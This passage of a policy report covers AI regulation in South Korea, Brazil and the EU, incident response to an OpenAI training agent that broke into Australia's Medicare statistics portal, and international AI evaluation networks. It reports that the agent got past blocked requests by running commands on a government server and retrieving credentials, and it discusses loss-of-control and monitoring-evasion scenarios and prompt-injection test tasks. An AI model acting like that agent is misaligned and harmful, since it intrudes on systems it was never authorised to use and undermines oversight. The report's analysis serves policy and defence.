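South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes the country as the first to set formal safety requirements for high-performance AI. The trigger is narrower than the EU's, because a model must have used at least 10^26 operations in training, be at the state of the art, and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would carry systemic risk under EU law but fall outside the Korean safety rules.

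Those rules may not apply to any model. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a repost of a January 2026 news report, says the government believed no existing model met the conditions. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's training had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier. If both are right, the other two conditions must have excluded Grok-3, which leaves the government a lot of discretion.

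A developer that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must set up a system for handling incidents and send its results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A draft notice described by Baker Botts sets deadlines for this measured in months. If the developer neglects these duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to fix the problem. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety.

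Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI where the law requires it, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Neglecting the safety duties is not one of them, so the ministry can fine a developer for that only after the developer disobeys a corrective order. Even then the fine is small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000).

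*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government refused to suspend the duties in its AI law but promised to suspend fines. The law firm Shin & Kim adds that the grace period, which lasts at least a year, also covers investigations and corrective orders. The ministry therefore does not plan to take the first step towards a fine before January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell", which is fair as far as penalties go.

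Korean regulators fine foreign companies heavily when the law allows it. In July 2026 the privacy regulator fined TikTok 10.31 billion won, more than 340 times the maximum under the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To Korea's Personal Information Protection Act*. Since September the regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their total revenue for the worst breaches. The AI Act's weak penalties look like a deliberate choice by a government that wants to promote the industry. Parliament could raise them without creating a new kind of law.

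Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 would be more demanding, but it has not become law. The Senate approved a version in December 2024, and the bill was still in committee in July 2026. The Senate's version has no compute threshold. It would require the developer of a general-purpose model to assess the model's risks, including systemic risk. If the developer finds systemic risk, then before putting the model on the market it would have to document its tests and the dangers it could not remove. It would also have to report serious incidents by a deadline that regulators would set.

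This approach can cover a dangerous model that needed little compute. Its weakness is that developers assess their own models first, so a company that finds no systemic risk avoids the extra duties until a regulator challenges it. The Senate's version would let regulators suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement.

To compare the fines, take an invented American developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, of which $200 million comes from Brazil:

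| | Trigger for the extra duties | Main duty | Route to a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Test the model and reduce systemic risk | Breach of the duty, or refusal to cooperate | $600 million |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, state of the art and severe risk | Assess and reduce risk, send results to the ministry | Disobeying a corrective order | About $21,000 |
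| Brazil (Senate version) | Developer's assessment of systemic risk | Document tests and remaining dangers before release | Breach of the duty | $4 million for each infringement |

The Brazilian fine is much smaller than the European one mainly because the bill counts only revenue earned in Brazil. That makes the fine easier to collect, since the company has business there to lose, but $4 million is unlikely to change how a $20 billion company trains its models. The EU can threaten to fine companies a share of their worldwide revenue because few would give up the European market to avoid paying.

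### Whether EU rules spread worldwide

If companies apply European rules everywhere, Peru benefits without passing a law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The best-known example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with it, and many then found that keeping a weaker system for other countries wasn't worth the trouble.

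Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views of whether EU rules will change how AI companies operate worldwide. J. Christoph argues that a company can keep the expensive part, the model, the same everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European officials a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. M. V. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost so much that the code becomes the worldwide standard for the companies that signed it.

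The two are closer than they seem, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU requires changes to them early enough. They disagree about whether a company can separate a given safety measure from the model, and the answer depends on the measure.

A developer can easily limit paperwork to Europe. It can limit filters fairly easily too, since they run alongside the model. Anthropic already varied its safeguards by customer with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could probably vary them by country. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is harder to limit to Europe, because selling an unfiltered version elsewhere would mean training a second model. Protection against theft is harder still to limit. If a company stores the same weights in Virginia and Frankfurt, guarding only the Frankfurt copy achieves very little, because a thief could take the Virginia copy.

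Evaluations done for one jurisdiction can partly benefit others. When a company tests a model for Europe, the results also apply to the same model in Peru, but the company need not share them with Peruvian officials. Those officials benefit only if the company fixes any problems for all users.

심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports an Amazon cloud official's view that conflicting national rules are expensive because they force companies to rebuild a service for each market. That would give companies a reason to follow a single standard worldwide, but Amazon has an interest in lighter rules, and rebuilding a service is not the same as retraining a model. Leicht also thinks wholly separate AI products are infeasible. He accepts that strict conditions for entering a large market would change how companies develop models, but doubts that the EU can enforce them.

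European rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them, but the evidence of this is weak for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government based a bill closely on the EU Act, but two Chilean experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form.

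Researchers could test whether companies apply the same safeguards in different countries by opening accounts in Germany and Peru, sending the same dangerous requests to the same model, and comparing the refusals. With 200 requests from each country, refusal rates of 95 percent in Germany and 85 percent in Peru would be clear evidence of a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments. AISI or even a much smaller institute could afford this.

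Equal refusal rates would not prove that the EU was responsible, because a developer might have added the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation or meet California's requirements. Researchers would need to find a measure that only the EU requires and check whether developers adopted it everywhere soon after the EU asked for it. They could also compare companies that signed the code with those that did not. The best evidence would be internal records showing what a company changed before a European launch, why, and what a separate version would have cost. The Commission, unlike Peru, can now demand such records.

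## Preparing for incidents and responding to them

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI 83 days later. At the time of the break-in, it had no AI law that would have let it demand a developer's internal records. The agent did little damage, but the government and OpenAI have since released enough detail to reconstruct the response almost hour by hour.

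### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and offers overall spending figures on a statistics website for researchers. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company explained that the model had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

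The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in California). After some of its requests to the portal were blocked, the agent ran commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It also read internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

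OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led it to search old test runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that show what happened next. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, and at 6 p.m. they took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The prime minister,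 Anthony Albanese, told the public at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

| Interval | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Email to portal going offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| Portal going offline to public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 days |
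| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. If Services Australia had read the email at once and taken the system offline within the hour, the flaw would still have been open for 83 days instead of 88. The agency's five-day delay would matter far more during an ongoing attack.

The released timeline records no Australian alarm before the email arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which makes the lack of an alarm more worrying.

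OpenAI's first email about the breach said there was no evidence that the model had reached any credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This correction is serious because an agency that knows an intruder has its credentials will change them immediately.

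Accounts of what happened at the other websites also changed. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first described the agents' contact with three of them as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a crime statistics site in New South Wales had returned operational logs. The company had said it delayed its notice to establish the facts first, but the notice still missed the credentials after at least 29 days.

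### What Australia could do without OpenAI

Services Australia could have detected the break-in on its own. Ordinary monitoring software can raise an alarm when a server behaves abnormally, as a statistics server does when it starts running an outsider's commands before dawn. In July the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on using AI agents in cyber defence that recommends logging, live monitoring and alerts for unauthorised behaviour. Old public websites need much the same measures, but governments run many of them, and this one held nothing that looked worth stealing.

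The agent would have been easier to catch in OpenAI's training system, where no foreign government can install monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches its training runs in real time and gets an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. No measure Australia could take alone would have saved as much time.

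A government and a developer also each need a contact at the other who answers quickly. Neither had one in September. The Australian Signals Directorate reached OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, but the call it arranged with the security team in San Francisco was not due until 22 September, twelve days after the email. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by software. Even when leaders have a good relationship, both sides need a staffed emergency number. Australia could at least call a local OpenAI office, whereas Peru might have to start by writing to a public inbox in San Francisco, just as OpenAI wrote to one in Canberra.

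Australia could disconnect the portal without outside help. The agency discussed what the shutdown would disrupt, then shut the portal down about half an hour after telling the Australian Signals Directorate. Private hospitals and power companies are harder to disconnect, so a government needs legal powers over them before an emergency. Australia has had some such powers since 2021, when parliament allowed the home affairs minister to give directions to critical infrastructure companies during a serious cyber incident. But if the agent had still been running, only OpenAI could have switched it off.

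Services Australia and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. By then the break-in was almost three months old, and an agency that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no record of it to check. OpenAI held the agent's instructions, the record of its steps and the list of its other targets. The company says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of such data, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A small state could not do that search even if it had the data. It can ask a developer to preserve the records of runs that involved systems in its territory, but it needs the developer or a foreign court to cooperate.

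A government can warn its own public at any time, and Australia's reason for waiting seems to have been partly political. On 18 September the agency's head of cyber security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, although the portal was already offline. The delay probably did not harm patients, because the portal did not hold their data. It could have harmed other agencies with similar old websites, which needed a technical warning well before any public announcement.

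An investigation also depends on the developer's help, and someone has to start it. When the breach became public, Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court or police investigation has tested that claim.

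Auditors had warned about the agency's weaknesses before the breach. The Australian National Audit Office rated its management of cyber incidents only "partly effective". Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* adds that the agency was not well placed to keep its services running or recover from a disaster. In a separate audit, the office found that between July 2019 and June 2025 the agency had processed only 27 percent of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. A state can fix these problems without anyone's permission, and until it does, it will not act promptly on faster notices from developers.

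### A duty to report incidents

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review he had ordered after the breach. He promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and said that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning unintended actions by a model. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The full review remains secret, apparently for national security reasons.

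None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommended that officials consider deadlines for reporting, and set no rule or start date. The parliamentary inquiry that questioned Kwon was due to report separately by 30 November. Its report was to cover whether existing laws are adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

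The review listed six duties for the government to consider. According to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's life, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish a safety framework and keep up with changes in the rules. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. It had no statutory powers and heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, but it would become part of a legal regime if parliament agrees.

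The review also proposed a new crime, "failure to prevent". Ordinary hacking offences depend on what a person meant to do, and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter the portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would be guilty of the new offence if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would still need the company's records to show what steps it took.

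Britain is at an earlier stage than Australia, which has promised to write a duty for companies to report serious AI incidents. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced measures to make the country more resilient to AI risks. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), they include improving the government's cyber defences and considering how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents.

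Both governments will have to decide which incidents count. A law that covers only grave harm would have missed the Medicare breach, which Services Australia rated as "low" impact. The reporting duty in California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. The Medicare case was valuable as a warning because it showed a model evading controls while the stakes were low. To capture such warnings, a better trigger would be unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage.

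The deadline matters less than it seems. Suppose Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery. OpenAI would have had to send it by 15 August, which is 26 days earlier than it did:

83 days − 26 days = 57 days

The government would still have waited 57 days, and for nearly all of that time OpenAI didn't know that anything had happened. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also reward the company for not looking, because a developer that monitors its agents less carefully will find less to report. Australia therefore needs a duty to monitor agents alongside the duty to report what they do.

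Penalties create a similar problem, because a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers check every word before it reports anything. The Australian plan is expected to give some protection to companies that report on time. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law. Kwon said his company had learned to give notice even with partial information. This is the right approach, provided the law also requires corrections. Services Australia would have been better off with a prompt first notice and a later correction about the credentials than with the late, incomplete notice it got.

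### Reducing the damage from any model

Reporting rules help only if someone can use the reports, and criminals who use open-weight models will not submit them. Other measures work regardless of who or what causes an incident, and a government can start most of them without developers' cooperation.

The most obvious preparation is to repair software faster. In 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, even though Microsoft had released the repair two months earlier. Defenders may now have much less time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. HeadTopics does not report how the gap was measured, and attackers never exploit most flaws, so it is best to treat 10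 hours as a fast case.

Even in that case, it is possible to work out what frequent patching achieves. Suppose a flaw and its repair become public at the same random moment, an attacker strikes 10 hours later, and a company installs repairs once a day. The attacker wins if the next scheduled installation is more than 10 hours away:

(24 − 10) / 24 ≈ 58%

If the company patches once every 91 days, or 2,184 hours, the attacker almost always wins:

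(2,184 − 10) / 2,184 ≈ 99.5%

Daily patching, which the Australian Signals Directorate advised in April, is a great improvement but still usually fails against the fastest attackers. Installing patches automatically would help more. Having fewer systems to patch would also help, and the Australian review recommends that agencies shut down or isolate systems that don't need the internet. The minister for government services has asked for the Medicare portal's data to be moved to a newer, better protected site, where flaws in the old portal would no longer put it at risk.

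The Australian government committed A$586.9 million to its 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy, about twenty times the AI Safety Institute's four-year budget. This includes A$143.6 million to protect critical infrastructure and A$290.8 million mainly for citizens and small businesses. But in June 2026 the Medicare portal was still online with a flaw that gave outsiders control of the server, so the total is a poor guide to whether the money reached the weakest systems.

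Sometimes the safest response is to switch a system off, and then people need another way to do the work. In October 2026 the Australian government had to take several websites offline after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Hospital pharmacies and power grids can't stay down for a week the way a statistics page can. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough staff knew how to use them. A country that automates its grid and retires those engineers saves money each year but loses the ability to restore power this way.

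Biological threats need separate measures because fixing software won't stop an epidemic. Someone who gets a model's help to design a pathogen usually still has to obtain physical DNA, often from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. An attacker may evade these checks by splitting an order among several companies or choosing one that doesn't screen.

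AI can also help to disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported using AI tools to redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. Once repaired, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. A state can require DNA companies on its territory to screen orders and forbid its own laboratories to buy from companies that don't, but it can't stop a foreign company from supplying an attacker in a third country. Britain issued voluntary guidance on screening in October 2024.

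If an attack gets through, disease surveillance decides how early anyone notices. Hospitals can report unusual cases, and laboratories can test sewage or sequence samples from patients with unexplained illness. The benefit grows quickly because infections multiply. If cases double every three days and better surveillance finds the outbreak nine days sooner, the number of infections at the moment of detection falls by a factor of

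2^(9/3) = 8

An outbreak that would otherwise have involved 800 people then involves 100, so contact tracers have some chance of containing it. This works for both natural and engineered viruses, regardless of which AI model an attacker used.

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers this whole chain, from prevention to detection and response. The government put its spending in the area at about £1.5 billion a year, more than twenty times AISI's annual budget. Most of that would be worth spending even without AI, since the strategy also covers natural outbreaks and diseases of animals and crops. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Britain has prepared for a pathogen designed with AI.

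Exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether plans work. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved about 950 people. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Covid-19 arrived less than four years later, before the government had acted on many of the lessons. An exercise for AI incidents could be as simple as sending a realistic report to an agency's public inbox in the middle of the night and measuring how long it takes to reach the people who can disconnect the system. At Services Australia in September, a report took more than five days to reach those people.

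### Whether past cyber crises favour joint action

Attacks and accidents of this kind cross borders, so governments may do better to prepare together. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, published by the British think tank Chatham House on 3 June 2026, argues for this based on earlier cyber crises. It cites WannaCry and a second attack weeks later that investigators traced to a Russian-backed group, and concludes that countries in a crisis need technical authority, trusted information, and private channels to each other and to companies. Most governments have little of this for AI.

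Chatham House says that middle powers can either align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to models, or coordinate with each other. It accepts that alignment brings benefits but argues that it does not guarantee allies access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, the American export-control order against Anthropic confirmed this.

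One proposal for coordination starts with the existing international network of AI safety institutes, which would share information about threats and support rapid-response teams that could work across borders. Governments would also set up groups in which companies and officials exchange warnings, as the cyber security industry has done. When bargaining with developers, governments would appeal to a shared interest in keeping customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels between the larger powers.

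The historical evidence shows clearly that information has to travel fast, but it can't show that countries with joint response teams would have lost less. WannaCry stopped spreading because one young researcher found a kill switch in its code, without needing an international institution. The damage it did in English hospitals came largely from computers that nobody had updated.

The Medicare case supports a shared list of incidents more strongly than it supports joint teams. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If it notifies each one separately, at whatever address it can find, no government can see the pattern. With a shared list, a cyber agency in Lima would have known which kinds of website the agents were breaking into, and could have searched its own logs before a notice came. Joint teams would have helped Australia less, because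 its agencies had the skills to confirm the flaw and only needed to know that it existed.

### Where resilience stops helping

Most resilience measures are designed for harm that ends. An attacker gets caught or gives up, an outbreak subsides, or an operator switches off a stray agent, and then people rebuild. A model that has permanently escaped human control might not stop causing harm, and it could learn from each failure.

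The difference shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose good preparation cuts the damage from an attack by 80 percent, from 100 units to 20. Against a single attack that is an excellent result. But if the same adversary can keep coming back, the prepared country has lost

5 × 20 = 100 units

after the fifth attack, as much as an unprepared country loses in the first. Defenders learn as well, and each attack might do less damage than the one before. Whether preparation is enough then depends on which side improves faster, and a state without frontier models would be relying on someone else's to keep up.

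Some of the same measures could still help at an early stage. A model that has escaped its developer's control needs computers to run on and probably money and passwords. Well-maintained, closely monitored networks leave it fewer places to run undetected. The Medicare agent obtained credentials and could write files to a government server, which is roughly what a model would need to gain a foothold. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept any access, and it was apparently still looking for a figure about skin medicines. The breach is therefore not evidence of a model seeking power, but it does show that a model seeking power would have found the same weakness and had 88 days to exploit it.

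Later on, a national government would have few useful options. It could disconnect its own networks, but the model would keep running on servers elsewhere, and a modern economy can't stay disconnected for long. Stored vaccines and manual switches would save lives for a time, but they wouldn't enable anyone to regain control. DNA screening might keep a model from obtaining one type of weapon if every supplier in the world took part.

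The value of resilience against loss of control therefore depends largely on how control is lost. If it happened gradually, with many small failures first, incident reports would give governments time to press for a halt while people could still switch the systems off. If a model learned to hide its behaviour from its developer, governments might never get that warning, because they may rely on the developer for information, as Australia did for all its early information in the Medicare case. To guard against that, a non-frontier state would have to influence what happens in California or China before the model gets out.

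## International networks and shared scientific evidence

A government that wants a developer in California to fix or delay a model needs evidence that the developer and other governments will accept. Few governments can afford to produce it alone. Britain, for example, spends about £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute. But countries can divide the work. If eight countries each translate the same English tests into a different language, each pays for one translation and can compare a model's behaviour in nine languages.

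Countries can also share software, train their staff by working together and agree on an account of the science. With that account, a minister from a small country doesn't have to begin every negotiation by proving that a risk exists.

### The network of institutes

The main group for joint testing is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in November 2024. It grew out of the AI Seoul Summit that May, where governments released a statement of intent on AI safety science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They do not include China, India or any Latin American country. In the network's *Mission statement*, the members planned joint research and testing, and said they would share the most relevant research results "as appropriate".

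In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement presents the new name as a sharper focus on measurement science, and covers public trust and adoption more than danger. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting. Two months later its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

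The Network's publications are a better guide to its work than its new name. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, testers should decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and choose an existing test that fits. They should check that the test isn't too easy for the newest models and that the answers weren't in the model's training data. They should also try to get the model's best performance, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

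The guidance is useful for a new institute, but it doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, or how to interpret the results. An institute that followed it could find out whether a model answers hard biology questions, but not whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

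AISI also describes a paper from the French institute that may help a poor country more than the joint guidance does. The paper advises testers with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises them to start with a light test and to test in more depth only if the light test finds something.

### A joint test of AI agents

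The Network's third joint exercise tested whether AI agents would leak private data or assist fraud, and whether they could hack. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States. Australia published the exercise in July 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Australia and Kenya could both contribute and learn, although neither had its own institute at the time.

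Singapore led the part on leaks and fraud. The testers gave two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not move real money.

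In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to mishandle. For instance, an agent asked to post a list of tweets was supposed to notice that one contained a password.

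On average, the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one 23 percent. Not every failure meant that an agent caused harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use its tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks.

The larger model's pass rate ranged from 33 percent in its worst language to 57 percent in its best. Some of that gap is chance. With 156 tasks and a true pass rate of 46 percent, the usual random error in one language is

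√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. If the model were equally safe in all nine languages, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 12 points on average. The actual gap was 24 points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But translation mistakes broke some of the simulated tools, and part of the gap may reflect the translations. English had the advantage only with the larger model.

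The human graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as safe. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders passed or failed doubtful cases, while others marked them as impossible to assess.

Two other models also graded the same work, and they disagreed with the human graders worryingly often. Depending on the language, the better model disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, the judge models classified the request as harmless. Their grading was usually more lenient than the human graders', but it was stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

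The judges generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. That is bad news for governments that hoped to test cheaply, because automated grading saves the most money where qualified human graders are scarce. The Network's guidance now tells testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a sample. The sample can be fairly small. If a judge model disagrees with people on 36 percent of tasks, the number needed to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points is

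1.96² × 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.10² ≈ 89

A Peruvian ministry could pay Quechua speakers to grade 89 tasks. It would then know whether it could trust the judge model with thousands more.

It could also reuse the more than 6,000 prompts that institutes translated for the Network's previous exercise and published in Singapore's free testing software. That exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested the ordinary chat answers of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human graders accepted 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. The judge model disagreed with the human graders most often in Japanese, 19 percent of the time. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that agents are both less safe than chatbots and harder to grade.

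Vij and colleagues also warn against translating prompts literally. Canadian testers graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested malicious use. Peru would need its own lawyers and native speakers to adapt the prompts, even if the software is free.

Britain led the hacking part of the agent exercise. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The participants varied one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of challenges had the largest effect, and letting a model process more than a million tokens brought almost no benefit.

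That last finding soon stopped being true. In AISI's own tests the following April, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A country that had adopted the 2025 limit as its standard would have badly underestimated the new model's capabilities. Network members therefore need to repeat the work on test settings for each generation of models, as well as share the results.

### Two reviews of the science

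The International AI Safety Report brings together published research. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and works with a team of writers who summarise the evidence and say where experts disagree. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The chair and the writers decide on the final text, so a government can object to a sentence through its nominee but cannot remove it.

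Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a summary can hardly dispute it afterwards. The AI report doesn't go through this approval, which makes it faster to produce and more independent but leaves governments less committed to its findings.

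It makes no policy recommendations because the same evidence can support different policies. Scientists can estimate how fast models are improving at hacking, but whether to delay a useful product because of that improvement is a political decision that depends on how much risk a country's people will accept. Leaving out recommendations also makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate people to the same panel. The drawback is that a ministry without specialists gets a careful account of the danger but no list of priorities.

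The United Nations has since created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February. According to the United Nations, they come from all five UN regions, and no country may have more than two members. Members serve for three years (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026). The consensus had weakened by the time of the appointments, when the United States asked for a recorded vote (New Kerala, *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*).

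| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Who takes part | A chair and writers, with advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Who controls the text | The chair and writers | The panel, without UN review |
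| Output | Main editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates | A report every year, and briefs on particular subjects if the panel wants them |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The UN panel has the broader mandate, but a review limited to general-purpose AI has more room to cover catastrophic risk. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it may not be able to assess the strongest models if they end up in state-run defence projects, as Leicht expects.

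The panel's advantage is its standing with governments that had no part in the earlier report. The United Nations (2026) sent the panel's preliminary report to every government on 1 July 2026, and the panel presented it the next week at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The preliminary report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a think tank on sustainable development. The panel had first met only four months earlier, so the report could do little more than summarise familiar research. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two reviews is not fully independent confirmation.

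The United Nations describes the panel as an "early-warning system". An annual report can't do that job for cyberattacks, where open-weight models have been 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Suppose a new capability appears at a random time of year and the experts stop adding evidence three months before they publish. The chance that their report covers the capability before anyone can download it is

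(4 − 3) / 12 ≈ 8% with a lag of 4 months

(7 − 3) / 12 ≈ 33% with a lag of 7 months

The panel could publish a brief more quickly if it saw the danger in time. Otherwise, both reviews are more useful for drafting a law or planning a budget than for deciding which software a hospital should patch.

### What members do not receive

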